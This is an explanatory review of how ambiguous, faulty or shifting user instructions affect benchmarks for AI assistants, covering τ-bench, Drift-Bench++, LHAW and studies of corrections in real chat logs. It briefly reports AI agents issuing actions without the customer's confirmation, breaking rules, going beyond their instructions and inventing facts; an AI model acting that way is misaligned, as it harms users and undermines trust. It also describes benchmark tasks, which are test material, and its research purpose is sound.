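# How noisy, ambiguous or inconsistent user instructions affect the evaluation of AI assistants

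## What does an evaluation assume about its users?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks for people who instruct them in ordinary language. Most are now built on large language models. Some only write replies, while others, which researchers call agents, can also take actions such as searching an online shop, changing a flight booking or editing a database. Researchers and companies compare assistants by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. An assistant's success rate is the share of tasks it completes.

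Every evaluation task needs someone to give the assistant instructions. The request is what the user writes to the assistant, and the intent is what the user wants at a given moment, whether or not the request states it. The assistant sees only the request, but whoever scores the assistant needs a record of the intent to score against. The simplest way to get that record is to assume that the request and the intent match. Most benchmarks make this assumption, although real users often write something other than what they want. A series of experiments from 2025 and 2026 measures how success rates change when the assumption is dropped.

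### The user as oracle

The assumption is easiest to see in a single question with an answer key. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately damaged questions about the contents of a database. One original reads "How many times did Brazil score during the game on November 6th?" The assistant can query the table, and the grader compares its answer with the one expected answer in the key. The damaged version leaves out the date, but the key stays the same. The table may hold several Brazil games, so an assistant that picks one is guessing. The sensible response would be to ask which game, but nobody can reply in a test with one question and one answer, and the grader marks the assistant's question as a wrong answer.

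Bao and colleagues call what the undamaged version assumes about instructions the Oracle Assumption. (In computer science, an oracle is a source that gives a program the right answer whenever asked; here the user has that role.) They define the assumption once as the premise that instructions are "always unambiguous and correctly specified", and once as the presumption that they are factually accurate, unambiguous and complete.

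*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) redefines this as a relation between what users say and what they want. Under its oracle communication assumption, the user's messages convey the underlying intent accurately and sufficiently throughout the conversation. A customer who wants something new halfway through can therefore still be an oracle, provided that she states the new wish in full. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks with changing goals because their simulated users do exactly this, which restores the assumption after every change. A fixed intent is thus a separate assumption, and a test can drop either one and keep the other. The two definitions were not developed independently, since Zheyuan Zhang and Yanfang Ye co-wrote both papers.

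### A customer with a script

Tasks that involve a conversation need a user who can reply. Most tests of this kind simulate the user with a program, usually a language model given a script. *τ-BENCH* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to customer service, and many of the later experiments reuse its design.

One script tells the language model playing the customer that it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these things, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The assistant can't see this script. It has tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and a document with the shop's rules, including that a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.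 The simulated customer opens with a request and decides when the conversation ends. Code called an executable verifier is then used to determine whether the assistant succeeded, based on the result of its actions.

In τ-bench, the verifier checks that the final database is identical to a goal state fixed in advance and that the assistant's messages contain whatever information the customer needed. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the task score is their product, so failing either check gives a score of 0. For Mei Davis, the only permissible change to the database is the return of the water bottle, with the refund to a particular credit card, and the figures 54.04 and 41.64 must appear somewhere in the replies. The verifier does not check how the conversation reaches that result. Yao and colleagues concede that a perfect score does not guarantee good conduct, because an assistant could, for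 instance, issue the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

τ-bench is less strict than an answer key, because a simulated customer such as Mei Davis does not have to say everything in her first message, and the assistant may have to draw her out. Researchers disagree on how to classify it. In their comparison of benchmarks, Bao and colleagues credit τ-bench with including faulty expression by the user, while Zhang and colleagues put its successor among the tests that keep the oracle assumption. Zhang's classification seems better for present purposes, because the script specifies what the customer wants. A customer in the airline tasks may ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a basic economy ticket, but the script already specifies what she wants in that case. She is not supposed to be wrong or unclear about her own wishes, even when she is wrong about the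 airline's rules.

If a script does not mention the preferred way of paying, the simulated customer may name one card in one run and another in the next, and the final databases will differ. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted a script, ran an assistant on it, read the conversation, corrected the script, and repeated this until they were certain no ambiguity remained. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task on which the assistant rarely or never succeeded.

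### The environments that later experiments reuse

τ-bench has two domains. In Retail, the assistant cancels or modifies orders that have not shipped yet, and returns or exchanges those that have arrived. In Airline, it books, changes and cancels flights, under thicker rules about baggage, cabin class, membership and combinations of payment. The company Sierra, where the benchmark originated, later released τ²-bench, in which the customer can act as well as talk. Sierra's *𝜏²-bench* describes a new telecom domain of this kind, where the customer has to restart a phone or change a setting while the assistant works on the network side. For the experiments in later sections the older domains matter more. τ²-bench carries over Retail and Airline, with 114 and 50 tasks, after an audit of their simulated customers, who had sometimes ended conversations too early or left out constraints.

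WebShop is an online store with no customer service. A request lists a product's features, options such as size and colour, and a price limit. The assistant searches, opens product pages, selects options and presses a button to buy. The verifier scores the purchase from 0 to 1 according to how well it meets the request. One request is for black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for under $20. Zhang and colleagues count 14 purchases that satisfy it. An oracle's request can therefore have more than one right answer, as long as code can recognise them all.

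### What the assumption buys

There is a practical reason to assume that the user's intent leaves nothing open. Without this assumption, a program could not check the goal state, and such a check is fast and needs no human or model to judge the conversation.

It also makes runs comparable. Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether an assistant that succeeds once will succeed again, so they defined a measure written pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If an assistant makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

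$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which the authors then average over tasks. With six successes in eight attempts, for example, the chance of two successes in a row comes out at 15/28, or about 54%. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time and long since overtaken, completed about 61% of Retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% of them eight times out of eight. That drop is informative only because the customer wanted the same thing all eight times. Had her wishes varied from run to run, part of the inconsistency would have been hers.

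Perhaps the best argument for assuming an oracle user, whose request fully determines the right outcome, is that any failure is then the assistant's fault. Even researchers who study what happens when this assumption fails rely on it. Bao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of three models had solved it in its undamaged form, so that later failures could not come from tasks that were impossible anyway. The oracle user is their control condition, without which no one could measure the effect of, for example, leaving out a date.

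They argue, however, that the usual benchmarks penalise any departure from immediate execution and so encourage blind obedience. This criticism is fair for test questions with an answer key, but weaker for τ-bench, where an assistant can ask as many questions as it likes without lowering its score. τ-bench can hardly show whether an assistant would notice that a customer has misdescribed what she wants, because its developers removed such cases one by one.

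### One keyboard, six ways to go wrong

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the Retail tasks with a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The customer asks for "clicky switches", but the verifier checks for the identification number of one particular item. Suppose the old keyboard has already arrived, the customer also wants the new one to be full size, and the shop has exactly one such item. An oracle would write, "Please exchange the keyboard from my last order for the full-size one with clicky switches." Other customers who want the same thing might word the request differently.

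| What goes wrong | What the customer writes | What the literal words pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise | "pls exchnage keybord from last ordr for the full size w clicky swiches" | The right keyboard |
| Ambiguity | "Please exchange my keyboard for the standard one with clicky switches." | The right keyboard if "standard" means full size, another if it means the usual key layout |
| Missing detail | "Please exchange my keyboard for a full-size one." | Several keyboards, the right one among them |
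| False premise | "My keyboard hasn't shipped yet, so just change the order to the full-size clicky one." | The right keyboard, through an operation that the shop allows only before shipping |
| Contradiction | "Full size, clicky switches, and it must be silent when I type." | No keyboard |
| Change of mind | The oracle's request; later the customer remembers the shared office and wants quiet switches | The right keyboard at first, then the wrong one |

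These defects call for different responses. A competent assistant should have no trouble with misspellings. It can discover the false premise by looking up the order. The customer also forgot to mention which switches they want, and the assistant can only find that out by asking. The change of mind is dangerous if it comes late, because the shop exchanges items from a delivered order only once, so an assistant that has already acted on the old request cannot correct it.

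The last two rows would both be called "inconsistent" in ordinary speech, but they differ in whether the user's intent changes. In a contradiction, the intent stays the same and the words conflict. In an intent shift, the user starts to want something different during the conversation, so each message may be accurate when it is written. Suppose a customer asks for "clicky" switches in her first message and "quiet" ones in her third. She may have wanted clicky switches all along and misspoke, wanted quiet ones all along and confused the terms, or changed her mind. If she changed her mind, the later message replaces the earlier one. Otherwise, there is no special reason to trust the later message, and the rule "follow the latest instruction" could give her the wrong switches. The transcript alone may not show which of these happened, especially when the shift is silent, meaning that the user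 does not announce it.

An evaluator can grade such a conversation only with a record of the user's intent that is separate from the user's words. Zhang and colleagues use a program that stores the current intent as a list of requirements and replaces it at a known point in the conversation. Their customers can add a requirement, drop one, change a value (quiet to clicky), or switch to a different task. Mei Davis's instruction about what to do if only one transaction is possible is not one of these changes, because her script includes that condition from the start.

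### Four families of fault

A communication fault is a defect in a request that makes it differ from the user's intent or makes that intent harder to recover. Bao and colleagues objected that earlier lists of such faults were built around particular tasks, overlapped and left gaps, and they looked for a principle in three older theories. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to be relevant, sufficiently informative, truthful and clear (his maxims of Relation, Quantity, Quality and Manner). The philosopher J. L. Austin studied utterances that perform actions, such as promising or ordering, and the conditions under which they succeed. The psychologist Paul Watzlawick and his colleagues stressed that people interpret a message through its context and the relationship between the speakers.

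These give four families of faults, with eleven types in all. Ten of the types appear in the prompts that Zhang and colleagues use to write and check faulty requests.

In *intention* problems, the user's goal is hard to tell from the wording of the request, which violates the maxim of Relation. In contextual irrelevance, the user buries the request in unrelated talk. One of the damaged database questions, for example, opens with the state of the stock market before asking about silver medals. In indirect intent, the user describes a situation without asking for anything.

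A request has a *premise* problem when it rests on something untrue. Austin's conditions matter most here, since an order cannot succeed if what it takes for granted is false, but Grice's maxim of Quality also applies. A false presupposition treats something fictional as real, as when a question about prize-winning films refers to a "2025 AI-generated festival" that does not exist. A factual error gives a wrong name or value, such as Pan Am instead of United Airlines.

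*Parameter.* A program needs certain values to execute an action, and the request supplies too few or too many, which violates the maxim of Quantity. Information is insufficient when, for example, the Brazil question omits its date, and irrelevant when the request includes an extra requirement that the user does not really have.

Problems of expression occur when the wording of an instruction allows more than one meaning, which violates Grice's maxim of Manner. The types are lexical ambiguity (a word with two senses), syntactic ambiguity (a sentence with two structures), referential ambiguity (a phrase such as "that one" that could refer to several things) and vagueness.

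This scheme is based mostly on Grice's maxims, with one maxim for each family. The fit is imperfect because Grice also studied how people convey meaning by seeming to break the maxims. For example, someone who remarks that the office is cold is asking for the heating to be turned on. A colleague would not consider that request defective, because indirect intent is a fault only when the listener might miss it.

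The boundaries between types are also unclear. Bao and colleagues give worked examples that place five of the types in their families, and the other placements follow from their descriptions of each family. Factual error could fit in another family, since a wrong airline is both a false belief and a wrong value in a slot. Their example of lexical ambiguity replaces "month" with "moon cycle", which is more an odd wording than a double meaning. Zhang and colleagues classify a shopper's "options that fit my budget", used in place of a $20 limit, as insufficient information, though many readers would call it vagueness.

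Contradictions fit the ten types worst. None of the types is a contradiction, and each family that might apply captures only part of one. Suppose a customer asks for a clicky keyboard that makes no sound. This could be a premise fault, because she assumes such a keyboard exists, a parameter fault, because silence is one requirement too many, or a fault of expression, if by "no sound" she meant "not too loud". The choice depends on what she wants, which the request doesn't make clear.

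Combining faults does not introduce contradictions either. When Zhang and colleagues put several faults into one request, they assign each missing, wrong or ambiguous value to a different requirement, and a factual error must state the wrong value without mentioning the true one. A request could not, for example, name both clicky and quiet switches as the type to send. One of their airline episodes still comes close to a contradiction. A customer asks to move a booking to business class and also to cancel "my reservations for that trip". Zhang and colleagues classify the phrase as lexically ambiguous, since it may or may not include a second booking. The assistant took the request as two incompatible orders for the same booking and asked which one the customer meant.

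## How often do real users say something other than what they want?

Researchers deliberately wrote the faulty requests described so far. How much such faults matter in practice depends on how often real users make them. This is hard to measure because conversation logs contain users' requests but not their intentions. A few researchers judge from the request alone whether something is missing. Most count corrections in the user's follow-up messages, but a correction does not always show whether the user or the assistant made the mistake.

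### A platform with a record of intents

Zhang and colleagues looked for the types of fault they had defined in sessions from a deployed platform, which they call ProdAgent to hide its name. Its users give long tasks to agents that can browse the web, edit files and run scheduled jobs, like those run with the open-source program OpenClaw. The sample contains 16,596 sessions from a ten-week period, each with at least two user messages, because a correction can only follow an earlier message. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted.

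Users' intents had to be inferred from the conversations. The platform's quality monitoring had already attached a list of intents to each task, including explicit ones that the user had stated and implicit ones that the context suggested. Two language models from different families then judged whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request and, if so, identified the type of fault or shift. Approvals, information that the agent had asked for, and the ordinary next steps of a job did not count.

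The last rule probably causes the judges to miss some faults. If an agent noticed a missing detail, asked about it and got an answer, the session may count as clean even though the first request was underspecified. The judges also see no sign of a fault when a user accepted a wrong result without comment. But the sample excludes everyone who wrote a single message and got what they wanted, which raises the rate.

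The 23.7% is also a share of only the sessions on which the judges agreed, not of all 16,596. If they agreed on 80% of the sessions, for example, the rate in the whole sample could be anywhere from 19% to 39%, depending on how the disputed sessions were classified. The judges can also agree and be wrong. If a user receives a summary of sales and writes "by region, please", two models can agree that she left this out of her request when she only thought of it while reading the summary.

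Misaligned sessions also took substantially more tool calls than clean ones and received lower quality scores on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that miscommunication makes sessions measurably worse. The comparison can't establish this, though it is plausible. A complicated task is harder both to describe and to carry out, so it could lead to an unclear request, many tool calls and a poor result even if the unclear request did no harm. Poor work may also come first and prompt the user to spell out things that a better agent would have understood. The clean sessions are "matched" to the misaligned ones, which would help if the matching were on difficulty. The platform records difficulty, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain in the methods appendix what they matched on.

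Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Zhang and colleagues withhold the sessions under company policy and do not disclose how the platform annotated intents or quality. The paper does not name the platform's operator, but it is probably ByteDance, which seven of the eight authors list as an affiliation. Zhang and colleagues also use the result to validate their own benchmark. I would not dismiss the figure, but it is a single result from one platform.

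### Requests judged on their own

An older estimate doesn't use the user's later messages. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to help train chatbots. They had GPT-4 label a query critically under-specified if something important was missing and a good answer would be difficult without it. GPT-4 gave more than 23% of the queries this label, including "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why."

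Herlihy and colleagues tested the same GPT-4 classifier on artificial requests for films, gifts and house plants, from which they had removed known requirements. It recognised only 28 of the 202 critically under-specified requests, or 13.9%. Taken at face value, this means that the true rate in OpenAssistant could be well above 23%. But the test used a crude rule that counted a request as critical whenever it stated no more than one of the user's requirements. Under that rule, a request for a comedy with no other details is critical, though most people would happily recommend one. GPT-4 caught only 1 of the 99 critical film requests, against 23 of the 62 for gifts, so some of its errors may be reasonable disagreements about which requirements are important.

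Herlihy and colleagues formally define a query as under-specified whenever it does not determine the user's goal. Almost every request meets this definition, so when people label requests by reading them, the percentage they mark as under-specified depends on which omissions each labeller thinks matter.

### Counting what users write next

Studies of later messages avoid guessing what is missing, but they define corrections differently. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, distinguish repairs, in which the user corrects a misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), from reformulations, in which the user rephrases the same request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) has a category for re-attempts, with or without feedback on the previous answer. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) puts re-attempts and revisions in one category,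 separate from messages that extend or build on the task. *PersonaForge* (2026) searches sessions with agents for a list of words that signal an error.

A user who gets a story might reply, "Can you make it longer?" Shaikh and colleagues use this message as an example of a follow-up, which they take as a sign that the conversation is going well. *ThoughtTrace* would presumably classify it as an extension. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* has no category for building on a satisfactory answer, so it would probably classify the message as a re-attempt with feedback.

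| Source | Conversations | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ProdAgent sessions with two or more user messages | A later message repairs, revises or changes the request | 23.7% of sessions with strict agreement |
| Herlihy and colleagues | OpenAssistant | The query lacks something important | Over 23% of queries |
| Shaikh and colleagues | WildChat and Bing Chat | Repairs; reformulations | 18%; 5% of user messages |
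| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | WildChat | Re-attempts with feedback; without feedback | 26.5%; 4.8% of user messages |
| *ThoughtTrace* | Its own collection | Re-attempts and revisions | 2.9% of user messages |
| *PersonaForge* | Sessions with agents | The user's words signal an error | 38.7% of multi-turn sessions |

(WildChat is a public log of people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for their data. Bing Chat was Microsoft's chat service.)

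The widest gap is between two rows that both count re-attempts. Excluding opening requests, re-attempts make up about 43% of messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* and about 4% in *ThoughtTrace*. Users may have behaved differently because the two collections differ, but the categories differ too. In *ThoughtTrace*, 57% of all user messages are classed as extending or building on the task, a category that the WildChat count lacks. Counting half of those messages as re-attempts would close almost all of the gap. *ThoughtTrace* concludes that users rarely need to rephrase or retry. That conclusion is hard to accept or reject until someone applies both sets of categories to the same conversations.

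Three of the rates come to about 23%, if one adds the repairs and reformulations of Shaikh and colleagues. This is a coincidence. One is a share of sessions, one of queries and one of messages, and the difference in unit alone can be large. Suppose that each follow-up message has a 5% chance of being a correction, independently of the others. A conversation with five follow-ups then has a chance of

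$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

of containing at least one. The same behaviour could thus appear as 5% in one paper and 23% in another.

Real corrections are not independent, however. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues estimated a 12% chance of a correction at the start of a conversation and a 30% chance right after another correction. One failed exchange may lead to the next, or some conversations may be difficult throughout. The labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which matched the researchers' own labels reasonably well on only ten conversations from each collection.

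### Whose mistake was it?

A correction shows that the user was dissatisfied with how the assistant understood her request, but it does not necessarily mean that the request was faulty. In Shaikh and colleagues' example of a repair, there is nothing wrong with the user's request for a story, but the assistant also gives her a plan for writing one, and she replies that she wants just the story.

They also looked at MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. Only 3% of users' messages in it are repairs, against 18% in conversations with language models. They warn that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult, but a gap this large suggests that the repair rate depends a good deal on the listener. The models in the two chat logs gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns and asked for clarification in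 only 2%. Users who write exactly as before may correct newer assistants less often, or more often if they trust them with harder tasks, so a rate from an old log cannot be treated as a fixed feature of human behaviour.

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from the user's messages alone, how the user would continue the conversation. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low score may mean that faults in the request don't cause most corrections, but noisy labels or a weak predictor could also explain it.

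Work on agents focuses even more on the assistant's mistakes. In *PersonaForge*, by far the largest group of corrections concerns lost context, followed by wrong approaches, format errors, ignored instructions and invented facts. None of these groups covers user errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. It uses the term "misalignment", as Zhang and colleagues do, but to mean a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer pushes back. This includes cases where an agent breaks a rule or goes beyond what it was supposed to do, even if the instruction was clear.

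Some corrections do concern the original request. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which classifies students' messages to ChatGPT, separates corrections of a misread request from requests to elaborate or simplify an answer. One student writes "no i mean without using boolean", and another wants to keep a whole essay but cut it by about 300 words. The first student probably left out a requirement, or perhaps thought of it on seeing the code. ChatGPT may also have ignored an instruction in the original message not to use booleans, which a reader could check in that message. The log doesn't record whether the student had the requirement in mind from the start.

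Searching logs for corrections within one session misses users who correct a chatbot by starting a new one. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), participants reported how they usually correct a chatbot. Nearly all (94.1%) send a follow-up message, but 70.6% also copy an earlier prompt, modify it and send it again, 35.3% edit an earlier message where the interface allows it, and 23.5% start over. These percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so there may have been as few as 17 participants. Shaikh and colleagues looked for restarts among WildChat users with several sessions and found that 10.7% of sessions began by repairing or rewording a request from the previous half hour. They describe this as higher than the rate of repair within conversations, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 18%, so I take the 10.7% only as evidence that restarts are not rare.

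### Choosing faults for a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues found cases of all four families of fault (intention, premise, parameter and expression) and all four kinds of intent shift on ProdAgent. This result is one of the least precise, but it is the most useful to a benchmark designer because it gives some reason to include each type. However, the judges had to sort what they found into these types, so the result can't show that the types cover everything users get wrong. Contradictions, for instance, have no type of their own.

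The proportions of each type of fault are much less useful. Requiring two judges to agree distorts them by removing more cases of the types that are easy to confuse, such as vagueness and missing information. Counting corrections also distorts them, because it misses both common, harmless faults, such as misspellings the assistant understands, and harmful ones that go unnoticed, such as false premises that neither side catches. Even accurate proportions would not show how much attention each fault deserves, since a rare misunderstanding that leads an assistant to cancel the wrong flight may matter more than a hundred that lead it to write a clumsy paragraph.

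A benchmark that takes its requests from a real log can still misrepresent how common each kind of request is. Shaikh and colleagues built one from WildChat prompts by using their predictor to pick the 150 clearest cases in each of four categories, including one for prompts that need no clarification or follow-up. The prompts they expected to cause trouble include "I need to remove a heart." Equal categories are useful for comparing how assistants handle each situation, but an assistant's average score across them does not estimate how often it would satisfy WildChat's users.

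A calculation with invented success rates shows how much the mix of faults can matter. Suppose an assistant completes 90% of tasks when the request is clear, 60% when a detail is missing and 30% when the request rests on a false premise. On a benchmark where every request is faulty, it would score 57% if nine in ten faults were missing details, but 45% if the two faults were equally common. In a population where 23.7% of requests are faulty, its overall success rate would be about 82% with the first mix and 79% with the second. The choice of mix, which nobody can yet justify from logs, changes the benchmark score by 12 percentage points and the overall success rate by about 3. If designers include clear requests and report success separately for each fault, anyone with better data on their own users can recalculate the overall rate.

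## How is a test built around a request that is known to be faulty?

To blame an assistant's failure on a faulty request, a tester has to know what the user wanted, what the fault changed, and that the task was still possible. Creating a fault is easier than knowing its effect. For example, a tester might delete the price limit from a shopping task. If every suitable product was within the limit anyway, the deletion changed nothing, and an assistant that buys the right thing has not overcome any difficulty. If the shop never had a suitable product, the assistant would have failed even with the limit in place.

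Zhang and colleagues try to establish all of this programmatically in Drift-Bench++, a benchmark they built from WebShop and the Retail and Airline tasks of τ²-bench.

### Turning a task into a list of conditions

They write an intent as

$$I = (f, C),$$

where *f* is a frame that identifies the task and *C* is a set of conditions. Each condition has a slot, an operator and a value, such as "price, at most, 20 dollars". In WebShop the conditions are the product's features, its options and the price limit. In Retail and Airline they are the values that the assistant must enter when it changes the database, such as the identification number of the replacement keyboard. Looking up an order is not a condition, because it is a way of getting the task done and not something the customer wants. On all 114 Retail tasks, replaying only the changes gave the same final database as replaying the whole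 recorded solution, so the conditions lose nothing that matters to the score.

A program must also turn an altered list of conditions back into a task that runs, which can go wrong. If a passenger moves from basic economy to business class, for example, the program has to recalculate the fare and baggage allowance. The airline's software also does not enforce all of the airline's written rules, so Zhang and colleagues had to add their own checks, such as whether a passenger may cancel a given ticket.

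They discarded the tasks for which this did not work, which left 257 of 500 in WebShop, 98 of 114 in Retail and 40 of 50 in Airline. Some of the WebShop tasks were dropped because they had too few related tasks for the shopper to change her mind later, which is unrelated to faulty requests.

### Writing a fault and finding it again

A language model, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, then writes the faulty request. It receives the true conditions and an instruction to introduce one particular fault, but not the product the assistant should find. A model told to be ambiguous may still write a clear request, so three checks follow.

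Two models, Doubao again and one from DeepSeek, separately compare the faulty request with the true intent. Each describes the difference as an edit, such as "price limit withheld", and the request is kept only if the two edits match in structure, though their wording can differ. When both models quote an added requirement, for example, the quotations need to share only half of their content words. Either model can also reject a request on its own if it finds a value that the writer was supposed to hide.

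Next, a program searches the text. The text must contain every value that the fault leaves unchanged and any wrong value that replaces a true one, but no hidden values. If the fault is irrelevant chatter, the chatter must be at least 25 words long and no shorter than the request it surrounds.

The last check treats the faulty request as if the user had meant every word. Code applies the agreed edit, δ, to the true intent, which gives the literal reading of the request. It then works out which results would satisfy each of them:

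$$I_Q = \text{Apply}(I_0, \delta), \qquad Y_0 = \mathcal{O}(I_0), \qquad Y_Q = \mathcal{O}(I_Q).$$

Here *O* is the code of the original benchmark, the subscript 0 marks the true intent, and *Q* marks the literal reading. Each type of fault should produce a particular relation between the two sets of results, and a request that doesn't show it is rejected.

| What the fault does | Results of the literal reading | Example for a shopper who wants black wide-leg jeans |
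|---|---|---|
| Withholds a condition or makes it vague | All the true results and some others | "options that fit my budget" for the $20 limit |
| Substitutes a wrong value | Different from the true results | "grey" for "black" |
| Assumes something false | Different, and the catalogue must refute the assumption | "Since you probably don't have wide leg jeans", she asks for straight ones |
| Adds a requirement | Only some of the true results, or none | She also asks for faux fur |
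| Allows two readings | Each reading gives different results, and one gives the true ones | "regular" could mean the fit or the length |
| Adds chatter or only hints at the request | The same as the true results | A story about her week, then the full request |

(The budget and false-assumption wordings come from the benchmark. The others are illustrations.)

The chatter row is a useful control because the request still contains everything the assistant needs, so missing information can't explain a failure. An added requirement may mean that nothing in the shop matches the request, even though the shopper's real wish is easy to fulfil. Of the single faults, this is the closest to a contradiction.

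The rule for withheld conditions is weaker in Retail and Airline. Each task there ends in one database state, which can't "widen", so withholding the condition only has to change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues note that removing a required value usually makes the action invalid, and an invalid action differs from a valid one whatever the missing value was. A request that omits an order number would presumably meet the rule, even if the assistant could find the number by looking up the customer.

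### Fourteen purchases or twenty-five

In one faulty version of the jeans request from the first section, the shopper asks for "options that fit my budget" but doesn't mention the $20 limit. Both judges reported that the price was withheld, and the text check confirmed that only the price had been removed. The literal reading allows 25 purchases. The true intent allows 14 of them, so the other 11 must be too expensive. An assistant that picked one of the 25 at random would stay within the budget 56% of the time.

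A sensible assistant could do better than a random pick by choosing the cheapest of the 25 pairs, which is certain to cost less than $20 because 14 of them do. It would then buy the right jeans without knowing the limit or asking about it. The check therefore proves that the request lacks information that separates right purchases from wrong ones, but not that an assistant needs that information to succeed.

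The same jeans example also suggests that the check can reject a valid fault. Zhang and colleagues mention elsewhere that removing the size condition again gives 14 purchases, but different ones. The widening rule, as they state it, requires the new set to contain all the old purchases and at least one more, so it would reject a request that leaves out the size. Yet a human shop assistant would ask for the size. The purchases probably change because WebShop's code treats a product and its selected options as one purchase, so dropping an option replaces the valid purchases instead of adding to them.

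### What the rejections say about unchecked faults

The three checks rejected 31% in WebShop, 47% in Retail and 48% in Airline, leaving 1,780, 555 and 208 faulty requests respectively. Zhang and colleagues do not say what these are percentages of. The writer gets four attempts at each combination of task and fault (eight for factual errors and for lexical and syntactic ambiguity), and a combination is dropped only if every attempt fails, so the rates could refer to single drafts or to whole combinations.

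The counts appear to be of combinations of a fault type and a task. Ten fault types and 257 WebShop tasks give 2,570 combinations, and 1,780 is 69% of that. In Airline, 208 out of 400 is 52%. Both results are consistent with the published rejection rates. Retail fits less well, because 555 out of 980 would mean a rejection rate of 43%, and the published rate is 47%.

If this reading is right, the rates understate how often first drafts fail. If a benchmark kept the first draft of every WebShop request, the checks would reject at least 31% of them, and perhaps far more. If every draft had the same chance of passing, a 31% chance of four failures in a row would mean that about three drafts in four fail.

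Not all of these are necessarily bad requests. Some presumably lack the intended fault, others may contain it without any effect on the valid results, and the judges may have disagreed about some good ones. The percentages don't separate these causes, which matter in different ways. Suppose an assistant completes 90% of clear requests and 60% of those with a real fault. If 31% of the supposedly faulty requests were harmless, it would score about 69% on that set, and the measured drop would be 21 percentage points instead of 30. A rewrite that accidentally asks for something else makes the drop look larger, because an assistant that follows it exactly is marked wrong. An unchecked benchmark can therefore make assistants look too robust or too fragile, and readers can't tell which from its average score.

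### Letting agents show whether an omission matters

The problem of the cheapest jeans disappears if the tester watches what agents do. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took long tasks from three existing benchmarks: office work in a simulated software company, repairs to real software, and tasks that require a variety of online tools. A language model marks pieces of information in each instruction. It then gives each piece a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and for how easily an agent could recover the value (guessability). The priority of a piece is

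$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

For example, the name of a file that the agent must create scores 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent can't find the right one anywhere else. The name of an input file might score 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder's contents. The model then deletes one or two pieces of the request.

These scores only help to choose candidates. Agents attempt each shortened instruction several times, and the class of the omission depends on the results. If no attempt succeeds, the omission is *outcome-critical*. If some succeed but the attempts end in different states, it is *divergent*. If all succeed, it is *benign*, since the agents evidently did not need the missing information.

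Agents can also fail consistently because removing a detail from an instruction leaves a complete request for something else. One instruction begins "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the age range, it becomes a request for a longer list, and every agent that returns the longer list fails. When all attempts end in the same failure, a model judge therefore decides whether the agents followed the shortened instruction. If they did, Pu and colleagues call the variant a new task and discard it.

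Drift-Bench++ handles such cases differently. A shopping request with "tummy control" removed also reads as complete, but it would pass the widening rule as long as more jeans match it. Pu and colleagues' approach is better for testing whether an assistant notices that something is missing. Nothing in the shortened request hints at the omission, so an assistant could catch it only by asking about requirements in general, which would annoy most users. "Options that fit my budget" is a fairer test because it shows that a limit exists.

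Pu and colleagues generated 233 variants of 13 office tasks by deleting information. The variants comprised 146 that were outcome-critical, 54 that were divergent, 15 that were benign and 18 that were new tasks. About one omission in seven therefore either made no difference or produced a different task. The final collection has 285 variants from the three benchmarks and deliberately includes benign ones, which can show whether an assistant asks unnecessary questions.

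Agents also fail for other reasons, which weakens the method when the original tasks are hard. Agents rarely completed the office tasks in full, so Pu and colleagues chose those on which agents passed, on average, at least half of the intermediate checkpoints. Given complete instructions and three attempts at each task, the five agents solved 45% to 63% of the tasks behind the outcome-critical variants at least once, compared with 80% to 100% of those behind the benign variants. The "outcome-critical" label therefore reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the harm done by the omission. This is much less of a problem for the online-tool tasks, because each of three reference models had solved them beforehand.

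A variant's class also depends on the agent tested. On the software repairs, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them. As agents get better at finding missing information, omissions that once stopped them will become benign, and the trials will need to be repeated. The counts of 14 and 25 purchases, by contrast, stay valid until the catalogue changes.

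### A filter for tasks that models can solve

As their main safeguard, Bao and colleagues screened the tasks before adding any faults, keeping only those that at least two of three models had solved with full information. They chose "moderately capable" models for this, so stronger models should be able to solve the remaining tasks easily. A language model then extracts the action, the required values and the expected output from each task, plans a fault from each family, and writes it into the request.

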